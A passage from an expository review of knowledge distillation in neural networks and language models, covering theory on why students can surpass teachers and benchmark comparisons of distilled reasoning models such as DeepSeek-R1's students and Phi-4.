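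Depending on its random starting parameters, a network may learn mainly to recognise grilles. Once this is enough to classify nearly all the training photographs, further training on the hard labels teaches it little about wheels, so it makes mistakes on test photographs in which the grille is hidden. An average of several networks does better because different networks learn different features.

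A single student can learn these extra features from soft labels. Suppose the teacher recognises BMWs by their wheels and gives a garbage truck with similar wheels a 9% probability of being a BMW. A student that looks only at grilles can't reproduce the 9%, so training pushes it to learn about wheels too. In self-distillation, the student learns some features because of its own random start and others from the teacher. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this amounts to combining two networks and distilling the combination. All the features were already in the photographs, so this explanation also answers the information objection.

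The proof assumes that the data has the multi-view structure and does not show that real data does. According to *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), Allen-Zhu and Li claim that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have this structure and that standard networks use it.

Under the smoothing account of self-distillation, a student uses fewer patterns than its teacher, while under the multi-view account it uses more features. Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that averaging works very differently in real networks than in the simplified models of extremely wide networks that Mobahi and colleagues use to connect their theory to deep learning. Smoothing more easily explains why accuracy eventually declines over many rounds, and the multi-view account more easily explains why averages of networks make such good teachers. Both effects could occur in the same network, with the student gaining some broad features and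 losing some fine ones.

### When the gain disappears

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study when a student can't beat its teacher. They analyse ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The teacher trains on correct values with noise added, and the student trains on new examples that the teacher has labelled. Both models are linear, and each has its own penalty.

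In this setting the best penalty for the teacher has a simple formula:

best penalty = variance of the noise × (number of inputs / number of training examples)

With a noise variance of 0.2, 1,000 inputs and 2,000 examples, a student can never beat a teacher whose penalty is 0.1 or more. A lower penalty is too weak, so the teacher fits some of the noise, and the student's own penalty can remove part of it. A student with more training examples than inputs then beats the teacher with any sufficiently small penalty. A student with fewer examples than inputs needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

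Moniri and Hassani also describe two ways a student can beat a well-trained teacher. First, the student's penalty can suit the task better, for example by penalising irrelevant inputs more heavily. Second, the student can already know part of the task from pretraining. In this case, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part common to many tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part. The student already knows the hard part and learns the easy part from the teacher, so it ends up with both. This is a mathematical version of the elicitation explanation.

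The pretraining model also lets the student's internal features change during training, whereas Charikar and colleagues kept them fixed. This is more realistic, since Burns and colleagues found much larger gains when they updated the whole network than when they trained only the last layer. But the theory covers only a single training step on a two-layer network.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student without pretraining can learn features its teacher can't. Its artificial images contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with random noise. In a photograph of a dog, the easy signal might be the face and the hard one the tail. The teacher is a linear network that can learn only the easy signals, so it has to guess when an image contains only hard ones. But it correctly labels images that contain both, and the student can learn from those images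 which labels the hard signals go with.

Whether it does so depends on how many images the teacher has labelled:

- With too few, the student memorises the noise and does about as badly as its teacher.
- With more, it still memorises every label, including the wrong ones, but it also learns the hard signals and beats the teacher.
- With many, it learns both signals early in training and becomes almost perfect. It then begins to fit the teacher's wrong labels, and its accuracy falls back to the teacher's level or below.

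Oh and colleagues prove all of this except the final decline, which they observed in simulations. In those simulations, 30% of the images had only hard signals. A teacher that guesses on those images should be right about 85% of the time overall, and theirs scored 85.1%. They gave the student 75, 2,000 and 20,000 labelled images and saw the three outcomes in turn.

They then tried altered photographs of handwritten digits, in which some digits were very faint and all were surrounded by noise. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

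| Images labelled by the teacher | Teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 | +0.7 |

The gain appeared and then shrank, as the theory predicts. But the student's accuracy typically varied by 1.2 to 4 points from run to run, so the shrinking could be chance. The theory also requires many images that contain both an easy and a hard signal. If the teacher never labels such an image, the student has no reliable way to learn what the hard signal means.

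Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the most accurate of several weak teachers may not be the best one for a student to learn from. Their result is for squared loss and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels. The graph used for the misfit theorem shows why. Teachers at (3, 4), (5, 0) and (0, 5) all have a squared error of 25. A student that can move only along the horizontal axis has an error of 9 after learning from the first teacher, 25 from the second and 0 from the third. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one and 6 with the other.

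No amount of unlabelled data can show which teacher is better. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the teachers give identical answers and the students make identical predictions, but the correct answers differ. Training on one of the teachers reduces the error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Without correct labels, any rule for deciding whether training on this teacher helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Relatively few correct labels may be enough, because the number needed to choose among teachers depends on how many teachers there are, not on the size of the student.

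All of Li and Cai's experiments use artificial data, and their results don't cover training a whole neural network. In one simulation, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teachers' errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often structured errors weaken this correlation among real teachers. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from teachers unlike themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, which is some evidence that this happens.

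## Reasoning distillation in language models

The teachers in these proofs supply labels or numbers. A reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering, can also supply this written work, called a reasoning trace. Reasoning distillation trains another language model on these traces. The students often improve greatly but usually still score below their teachers. In most of the exceptions, the student also received information about which answers were right.

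### Three ways to train a student

In reasoning distillation, developers have the teacher write solutions to thousands of problems, usually discard those with wrong final answers, and fine-tune the student to predict the remaining solutions token by token. The method works with any teacher whose full solutions the developers can read.

Discarding wrong answers can make the training data more accurate than the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves each problem on 60% of its attempts. If it makes four attempts at each, at least one is right for 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4% of the problems, and every solution left after filtering has the right answer. But filtering adds no solutions to problems the teacher never solves, and it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

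In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions. At each point in the student's text, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence,

Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the student's probability for token i and pᵢ is the teacher's. It is zero when the two agree and large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. The student therefore gets feedback on the situations its own writing leads to, including those that follow its own mistakes, which the teacher's solutions may never contain. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which this was faster and more effective than training on the teacher's text. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, though, so it is rarely available to outsiders who see only a model's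 answers.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers needs no teacher. It often uses GRPO, as Kumar and colleagues did for speech recognition, but scores each attempt with a program that checks the final answer. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit or blame, so it provides little information about which step went wrong. Reinforcement learning is a natural baseline for reasoning distillation because it uses the same problems and correct answers that a developer needs to filter a teacher's traces.

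### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made the students by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models for two or three passes through 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones.

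The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. For the no-teacher baseline in the last row, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
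| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
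| Qwen, reinforcement learning alone | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

All six students scored below R1 on all four tests. But the 32-billion-parameter student beat its baseline trained without a teacher by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench.

The baseline was trained extensively, generating more than five million solutions over 10,000 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. But the distilled student also benefited from the computation used to train its teacher. DeepSeek used about 142,000 GPU-hours to train R1 and its precursor R1-Zero, not counting the pretraining of their shared base model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

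*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found the same pattern with far fewer examples. The student was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned on R1's solutions to 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. On later AIME problems, another mathematics competition and GPQA, it outperformed the best models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone. Those models had typically used orders of magnitude more problems and computation.

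DeepSeek's distilled students scored higher than their teacher, R1, on AIME, but the comparison doesn't show that they surpassed it. Each student made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 83.3% of the problems and the 70-billion-parameter student solved 86.7%, while R1 solved 79.8% with single attempts. The extra accuracy comes from voting, which would probably help R1 too, and the test has only 30 problems.

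### Compared with instruction-tuned models

DeepSeek did not compare the students with their untuned base models. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) came close to doing so in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, which tested 14 models on six kinds of reasoning problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday questions about causes. They compared R1's six students with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which had been trained to follow requests but not to write long traces. This helps separate the effect of the traces from the ability to understand a question.

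| Model | Instruction-tuned version | R1's student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 69.3 | 77.7 | +8.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 81.3 | 89.2 | +7.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 81.9 | 86.6 | +4.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 92.2 | 94.6 | +2.4 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 94.0 | 95.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 95.3 | 96.4 | +1.1 |

R1 averaged 97.2, higher than any student. The gains are small for the larger models partly because the problems are easy for them. The 14-billion-parameter student did beat R1 on relational reasoning (for example, working out who is tallest from a list of comparisons), scoring 97.7% to R1's 94.2%, a difference of about three questions.

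Hu and colleagues also compared the length of each model's reasoning with how long people took to answer the same questions. R1 wrote more on questions that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the instruction-tuned models. So they seem to have learned to write at length without learning when it is useful. However, human response times are only an indirect measure of difficulty for a language model.

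### The strongest teacher is often not the best one

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger teachers produce stronger students, using 11 reasoning models as teachers and five pretrained models as students. Each teacher wrote solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained each student separately on each teacher's solutions. They repeated the process three times and averaged the results. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for seven of the teachers and three of the students.

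| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's score | Qwen-3-14B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 30 billion | 92.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 83.4 | 69.5 | 42.7 | 24.4 |
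| Qwen-3-8B | 8 billion | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 24 billion | 71.0 | 68.8 | 47.6 | 30.6 |

None of the five students did best with the strongest teacher. The smallest student learned more from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model than from R1, which is about 80 times larger and scored nearly 9 points higher.

No student in the 55 pairs reached its teacher's score. The 14-billion-parameter student of Magistral-Small came closest, scoring 68.8 against its teacher's 71.0. The same student scored 77.4 when taught by QwQ-32B, which is higher than Magistral-Small's score but well below QwQ-32B's.

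Yang and colleagues looked for a way to predict which traces suit a student. One measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to each token of a trace. Traces with very low surprisal contain little that is new to the student, and those with very high surprisal may be too foreign to learn from. They added a second measure, each token's rank among all the tokens the student considers possible at that point, and divided a trace's total rank by its total surprisal.

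For example, if the student's second most likely token has a probability of 10%, its surprisal is 2.3 and its rank is 2, so its rank-to-surprisal ratio is 0.9. If the twelfth most likely token has a probability of 5%, its surprisal is 3.0 and its ratio is 4. Low ratios indicate text that the student would rarely write but still ranks among its most likely options. The ranking of traces by this ratio closely matched the ranking of students by their scores after training, with an average correlation of 0.86.

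On-policy distillation gives similar results. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best problem solver among four teachers was the least effective at teaching a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to how well a teacher's probabilities distinguish the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, which depends on more than the teacher's own problem-solving ability.

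A teacher may not need to solve the problems it helps to teach. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment on two small students, each paired with a teacher from the same training recipe and, separately, with one that had received further training. The students were distilled either on problems that both teachers solved or on problems that both failed. The further-trained teacher helped even when it solved none of the problems, while the same-recipe teacher didn't help even when it solved all of them. Problems that both teachers failed gave slightly larger gains than problems that both solved. In on-policy distillation, the teacher evaluates individual steps, and it can apparently do that usefully without reaching the right answer.

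### A correct solution may be too hard to follow

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, measured how well student models could use correct solutions. They took 1,000 verified solutions, showed a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each, and had it finish the solution four times. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0%, 85.5% and 91.9% of the time, respectively.

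The researchers then distilled each model from the next larger one in the family, using the teacher's probabilities for verified solutions. The table shows the change from the untuned student, in percentage points.

| Student's parameters | Mathematics (581 problems) | Programming (164 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
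| 8 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

The gains were smaller for larger students. Li and colleagues suggest that larger students can already follow most of the solutions, so matching the teacher's probabilities adds little. The changes in programming are small, since 3.66 points is six problems and 0.61 points is one.

### A small student that stays below its teacher

In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) distilled a model with 8 billion parameters, itself distilled from R1, into one with 0.6 billion to summarise and label news articles. The student trained only on the teacher's final outputs for 401 articles, without the reasoning. Three AI judges scored the summaries of 93 other articles against a checklist.

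| Model | Summary score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning teacher | 88.6 |
| Its students (average of three) | 75.1 |
| Non-reasoning teacher of the same size | 68.8 |
| Its students (average of three) | 56.9 |
| Untuned 0.6-billion-parameter model | 56.3 |
| The same model with two or three examples in its prompt | 70.2 |

Chaganti interprets these results to mean that a teacher's performance caps its students', so only a strong enough teacher can help. The two sets of students did trail their teachers by similar margins, 13.5 and 11.9 points. But two teachers are too few to establish a rule, and these students were not trained on reasoning traces. Most of the reasoning teacher's apparent contribution also disappears when the untuned model is given examples in its prompt, which cuts the students' lead over it from 18.8 points to 4.9.

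The students did surpass the teacher at labelling how urgent an article was, scoring 72.4% against 67.7%, but Chaganti warns against reading anything into this. One label was right for about 74% of the articles, and the students mostly chose it. Always choosing that label would have beaten both the students and the teacher.

### Where the student's reasoning comes from

As in Burns and colleagues' experiments with weak teachers, distillation could either bring out abilities a model already has or give it new ones. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tried to measure both. They took solutions written by three distilled models, split them into sentences, and calculated how probable each sentence was according to the distilled model, its teacher and the student before distillation. They sorted the sentences into four groups:

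- Shared sentences had nearly the same probability under all three models.
- Teacher sentences were much more probable under the teacher than under the original student.
- Student sentences were much more probable under the original student than under the teacher.
- Boosted sentences were about equally probable under the teacher and the original student, but distillation had changed their probability, usually by raising it.

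Suppose the distilled model writes "Let me check this with a smaller number" and assigns the sentence a probability of 60%. If the teacher assigns it 65% and the original student 5%, it counts as a teacher sentence. If the teacher and the original student both assign it 30%, it counts as boosted, which suggests that distillation brought out a habit the student already had.

On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the distilled models' output at each position in a solution. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the models analysed the problem and planned. The 70% figure combines both groups, so it shows that distillation changed most of what the students wrote but not how much of the change was new ability. Even teacher sentences were not necessarily new to the students, since a sentence only had to be much less likely before distillation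 to count as one.

The link between sentence type and correct answers is mixed. In one distilled model, LIMO-v2, correct solutions had more teacher sentences early on and more boosted sentences later. In the smaller models, boosted sentences were more common in wrong solutions. Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation also activates unhelpful habits. Alternatively, models may write differently on hard problems, which they are also more likely to get wrong.

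The student may also be better than its teacher at some individual steps. In *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (Saadi and Wang, 2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and its 7-billion-parameter teacher each proposed the next step from the same point in a solution, and a separate model judged both proposals. The student tied with or outscored the teacher at 28.8% of these points. The judge was built from a model closely related to the student, so it might favour the student's style.

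Saadi and Wang used these scores to strengthen training where the student's proposal compared well and weaken it where the gap was large. Across seven mathematics tests, the student's average rose from 39.57 to 59.96, compared with 57.17 for ordinary distillation and 61.63 for the teacher. Their student beat the teacher on one test, by 90.2 to 89.8, and the student trained with ordinary distillation also beat the teacher on one, by 85.5 to 85.1. With seven tests, a few such narrow wins are likely even if a student is slightly worse than the teacher overall.

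### Aiming past the teacher

Ordinary on-policy distillation tends to shrink a student's lead over its teacher, as it did on the household tasks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. *Learning beyond Teacher* proposes changing the target with a method called reward extrapolation, or ExOPD, which finds the direction in which the teacher differs from the student's starting point and goes further than the teacher in that direction.

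*ErrOPD* (2026) gives a formula for the push on each token:

A = [log p − log q] + (λ − 1) × [log p − log b]

Here p is the teacher's probability for the token, q is the student's current probability and b is the student's probability before training. A positive A pushes the student's probability up. With λ = 1, the second part vanishes and this is ordinary on-policy distillation. The default for ExOPD is λ = 1.25, which makes the student aim for probabilities proportional to

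p × (p / b)^0.25

Suppose a student initially gives one of two possible steps a probability of 20%, and the teacher gives it 60%. Ordinary distillation trains the student toward 60%, while extrapolation trains it past the teacher's probability, toward about 70%. The student can end up better than the teacher if that step is right, but it becomes more confident in a mistake if the step is wrong.

The justification for extrapolating comes from reinforcement learning. *D²-OPD* (2026) explains that, in a standard version of it, the ratio between a model's probabilities after and before training encodes how valuable each choice was in that training. But b in ErrOPD's formula comes from the student's starting point, not the teacher's. The ratio therefore also reflects other differences between the two models, such as size, and extrapolating exaggerates those too.

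### What checked answers add

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, compared on-policy distillation, ExOPD, reinforcement learning and their own method, Distilled RL, on the same student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter version after reinforcement learning with GRPO. In Distilled RL, the student writes several solutions and a program checks the answers. When a solution does better than the group's average, the method gives extra credit to the tokens that the teacher rates as more probable than the student does. The other solutions receive the ordinary penalty, with no influence from the teacher.

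The table gives average scores on ten mathematics benchmarks. The last column counts the benchmarks on which the student scored higher than its teacher.

| Training | Uses a teacher | Uses checked answers | Average | Ahead of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 46.33 | 0 |
| On-policy distillation | Yes | No | 55.97 | 0 |
| ExOPD | Yes | No | 56.57 | 0 |
| On-policy distillation plus GRPO | Yes | Yes | 56.38 | 0 |
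| DAPO, another reinforcement learning method | No | Yes | 57.13 | 1 |
| GRPO | No | Yes | 57.40 | 1 |
| Distilled RL | Yes | Yes | 58.96 | 5 |
| *Teacher* | | | *58.98* | |

Extrapolation improved on ordinary distillation by 0.6 points, but the student did not beat its teacher on any benchmark. Distilled RL matched the teacher on average, scoring higher on five benchmarks, the same on one and lower on four.

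Most of the improvement came from GRPO without a teacher, which raised the student's average by 11.1 points. Adding the teacher's guidance raised it by another 1.6. Ordinary on-policy distillation did worse than GRPO alone. The imitation loss seems to limit students, since none of the three methods that used it produced a student that beat the teacher on any benchmark, even when the student also learned from checked answers.

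Wang and colleagues had to restrict the teacher's influence to successful attempts. When they applied it to failed attempts as well, the average fell by 8.8 points. In a failed attempt, the extra weight on tokens the teacher prefers increases the penalty on them, which pushes the student away from the teacher's choices.

The experiment also included R1's smallest student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through reasoning distillation. It averaged 31.70 before further training, 36.86 after GRPO and 40.00 after Distilled RL, still far below its new teacher's 58.98. DeepSeek had also reported, without giving figures, that reinforcement learning significantly improves its distilled models further. Reinforcement learning after distillation can therefore keep improving a student without taking it past its teacher.

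Students have gained a larger lead over their teachers on tasks that require many actions in a row. Zhong and colleagues tried to stop students from losing the lead they gain partway through training. Their method ignores the teacher where it conflicts with a successful choice by the student, and keeps the probability of such choices from falling too low. Across two families of models and three sets of tasks, the method improved final success by up to 15.2 points over ordinary distillation and took students up to 20.0 points past their teachers. In all six combinations, the final student also beat the best student that ordinary distillation produced at any stage.

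This method uses information about which of the student's choices succeeded, which the teacher's probabilities don't contain. The size of the student's lead over the teacher doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that information. A fair test would be to train the same student on the success signal alone. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, that signal alone produced most of the gain.

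### A language model as its own teacher

In a single round of self-distillation, a language model writes solutions and then trains on them. The model before this training is both the teacher and the baseline, so a student that beats its teacher also beats its baseline, as with born-again networks.

DeepSeek used a version of this to build R1. It trained a model by reinforcement learning until its reasoning stopped improving, then had that model write several solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones. It trained a fresh copy of the original base model on these solutions and on examples of other tasks, then put it through another stage of reinforcement learning. Because of that last stage, R1's scores don't isolate the effect of self-distillation. That stage also complicates the comparison between R1 and its six students. DeepSeek credits the students' 800,000 training examples to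 R1 but describes collecting them from the earlier model, so the students' immediate teacher may have been slightly different from the R1 in the results.

Lee and Liang's programming experiment is a cleaner test of whether checking helps, because their model improved when it filtered its own solutions and got worse when it used them unfiltered. Checking is not always necessary, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues' smallest model improved at multiple-choice questions by training on its own unfiltered answers. The difference may be due to the tasks, because a single mistake can make a program fail completely, so unfiltered programs may teach the model more errors than they correct.

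## Released models said to have passed their teachers

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the teacher and the data, and most of them trained a baseline. Companies that release models rarely publish a comparison with the same model trained without the teacher. They seldom disclose how much of the training text a teacher generated, what else the model learned from or how much computation they used. They also often run the tests themselves.

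A released model that outscores its teacher shows that this can happen with a commercial developer's full training process, but the cause is hard to identify. Suppose a teacher wrote a tenth of a student's training text, people wrote the rest, and the developer finished with reinforcement learning on checked answers. If the student beats the teacher at mathematics, any of the three could be responsible.

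### Phi-4 and GPT-4o

In December 2024, Microsoft reported that Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, "substantially surpasses" its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at answering science and mathematics questions (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*). The researchers write that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, and they take Phi-4's results as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. The table gives both models' scores on all 13 tests.

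| Test | Subject | Phi-4 | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 74.6 | +5.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 50.6 | +5.5 |
| ArenaHard | Chat replies, scored by an AI judge | 75.4 | 75.6 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 70.4 | 73.0 | −2.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 84.8 | 88.1 | −3.3 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming, stricter checks | 82.8 | 88.0 | −5.2 |
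| DROP | Reading comprehension | 75.5 | 80.9 | −5.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 82.6 | 90.6 | −8.0 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 80.6 | 90.4 | −9.8 |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 47.6 | 57.6 | −10.0 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's private test | 56.2 | 72.4 | −16.2 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 63.0 | 84.8 | −21.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 3.0 | 39.4 | −36.4 |

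Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on two tests and lost to it on eleven. The win on MATH is not very remarkable, because a Qwen model of the same size also beat GPT-4o there, scoring 75.6. On GPQA, Phi-4 was the only one of the six models compared with GPT-4o to beat it, by about 11 of the test's 198 questions.

The researchers consider the SimpleQA score misleading because they trained Phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong, which lowers its score. Still, they estimate that models of this size can answer only 5% to 10% of the questions, so most of the gap would remain even if Phi-4 tried to answer them all.

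"Phi-4 Technical Report" tests the model on American mathematics contests from November 2024, held after all the training data had been collected, so that Phi-4 could not have seen the questions beforehand. Phi-4 outscored much larger models. This is good evidence that its mathematical ability is real, but it doesn't show where the ability came from.

### What else went into Phi-4

Microsoft pretrained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, counting repetitions. Synthetic text (text written by a model) made up 40% of the total, web pages rewritten by a model 15%, ordinary web pages 15%, code 20%, and material such as academic papers and books 10%. Some of the code was also synthetic. Microsoft breaks the mixture down by type of text but not by author, so outsiders can't calculate how much of it GPT-4o wrote.

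The synthetic text also contained information that GPT-4o did not supply. Much of it started from passages written by people, and the researchers ran synthetic programs to check that they worked. They also collected tens of millions of questions written by people. Where these lacked accurate solutions, a model wrote several and the researchers chose among them by majority vote. The student could therefore learn from better answers than the teacher usually gives.

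The lead on GPQA appeared only in the last phase of training. After fine-tuning, Microsoft used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better output in each pair.

| Stage | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 after fine-tuning | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| With the first round of DPO only | 53.6 | 80.5 |
| With the second round only | 52.4 | 77.6 |
| With both rounds | 56.1 | 80.4 |
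| *GPT-4o* | *50.6* | *74.6* |

The first round used questions with known answers. A program had the model finish each solution many times from different points and found single tokens that sharply changed its chance of success. In one algebra problem, two ways of clearing the fractions were equally valid, but the model reached the right answer more reliably after one of them, and the training pairs taught it to choose that one. Information about which choices help the student succeed comes from correct answers and the student's own attempts, and a teacher's text alone doesn't contain it.

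In the second round, GPT-4o judged pairs of replies written by itself, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4. This round alone also took Phi-4 past GPT-4o on GPQA, but by only 1.8 points, or three or four questions. Correct answers may therefore not have been essential. A teacher can sometimes recognise a better reply than it usually writes, as Lee and Liang's self-verified model could.

No baseline shows how Phi-4 would have done without a teacher, since every mixture Abdin and colleagues report testing included synthetic text. They also trained a slightly smaller model on synthetic text alone. It beat Microsoft's earlier Phi-3 on most tests but scored 14.8 points lower on trivia. This fits Phi-4's own results, which are strongest in reasoning and weakest in factual knowledge.

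### Phi-4-reasoning and o3-mini

In 2025, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million problems with solutions written by o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model and a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was also briefly trained with reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers.

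| Test | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMath (olympiad problems) | 76.6 | 81.9 | 74.6 |
| FlenQA (questions about long texts) | 97.7 | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 74.6 | 81.3 | 88.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.1 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| HMMT 2025 (student mathematics contest) | 43.8 | 53.6 | 67.5 |
| GPQA | 67.1 | 69.3 | 77.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 53.8 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
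| IFEval | 83.4 | 84.9 | 91.5 |

The students also slightly outscored o3-mini on parts of two other tests, which cover toxic language and listing books from memory. Their most substantial win was on OmniMath, which has over 4,000 problems. Abdin and colleagues attribute this win to o3-mini's weakness in areas such as geometry and discrete mathematics. But o3-mini's score there had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across runs, while no other model they ran had a standard deviation above 0.9. Some of o3-mini's runs may have gone wrong for technical reasons, which would exaggerate the students' lead.

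The AIME results are noisier because the test is short. Over 50 runs of AIME 2025, o3-mini's score ranged from 70% to 100%. The researchers also report that their models can surpass o3-mini's usual AIME 2025 score when they combine many attempts at each problem. As with DeepSeek's voting results, this comparison favors the student, because the teacher would probably also score higher with the same method.

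The student led o3-mini by 2.0 points on OmniMath before reinforcement learning, which added another 5.3. Microsoft did not report results for the same reinforcement learning on Phi-4 without o3-mini's solutions, so the teacher's contribution is again unclear.

The researchers also retested the original Phi-4 against GPT-4o on some general tests, but not GPQA or MATH. Phi-4 again scored lower on following instructions, programming and exam questions. Changing the AI judge for ArenaHard lowered Phi-4's score from 75.4 to 68.1 and GPT-4o's from 75.6 to 69.0, so scores from different reports may not be comparable.

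Distillation greatly improved Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-Mini, but the model did not convincingly beat OpenAI's o1-mini. According to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), distillation raised its AIME score from 10.0 to 43.3, and preference training raised it further to 50.0. The final model scored 0.4 points higher than o1-mini on MATH but 13.6 lower on AIME and 11.0 lower on GPQA.

### A win that the baseline shares

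Developers of recent leading models often use their own models as teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes companies compressing large models, merging several specialised models into one, and training a model on the outputs of a better-informed copy of itself.

In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a student distilled from Qwen3.8-2.4T beat its teacher on LiveCodeBench by 86.2 to 84.4 after fine-tuning, but it had already scored 85.7 before distillation. Distillation therefore accounts for at most 0.5 points of the 1.8-point lead, which a comparison with the teacher alone would not show. The teacher was much stronger on most tests. On GPQA, for example, the student improved from 83.3 to 88.4 after fine-tuning and 90.4 after reinforcement learning, while the teacher scored 92.9.

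Controlled studies give clearer examples of students surpassing their teachers. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), for instance, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1%, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher.

### Training on rivals' outputs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its Claude models without permission, using over 16 million exchanges collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic described distillation itself as legitimate and said that leading developers routinely distill their own models.

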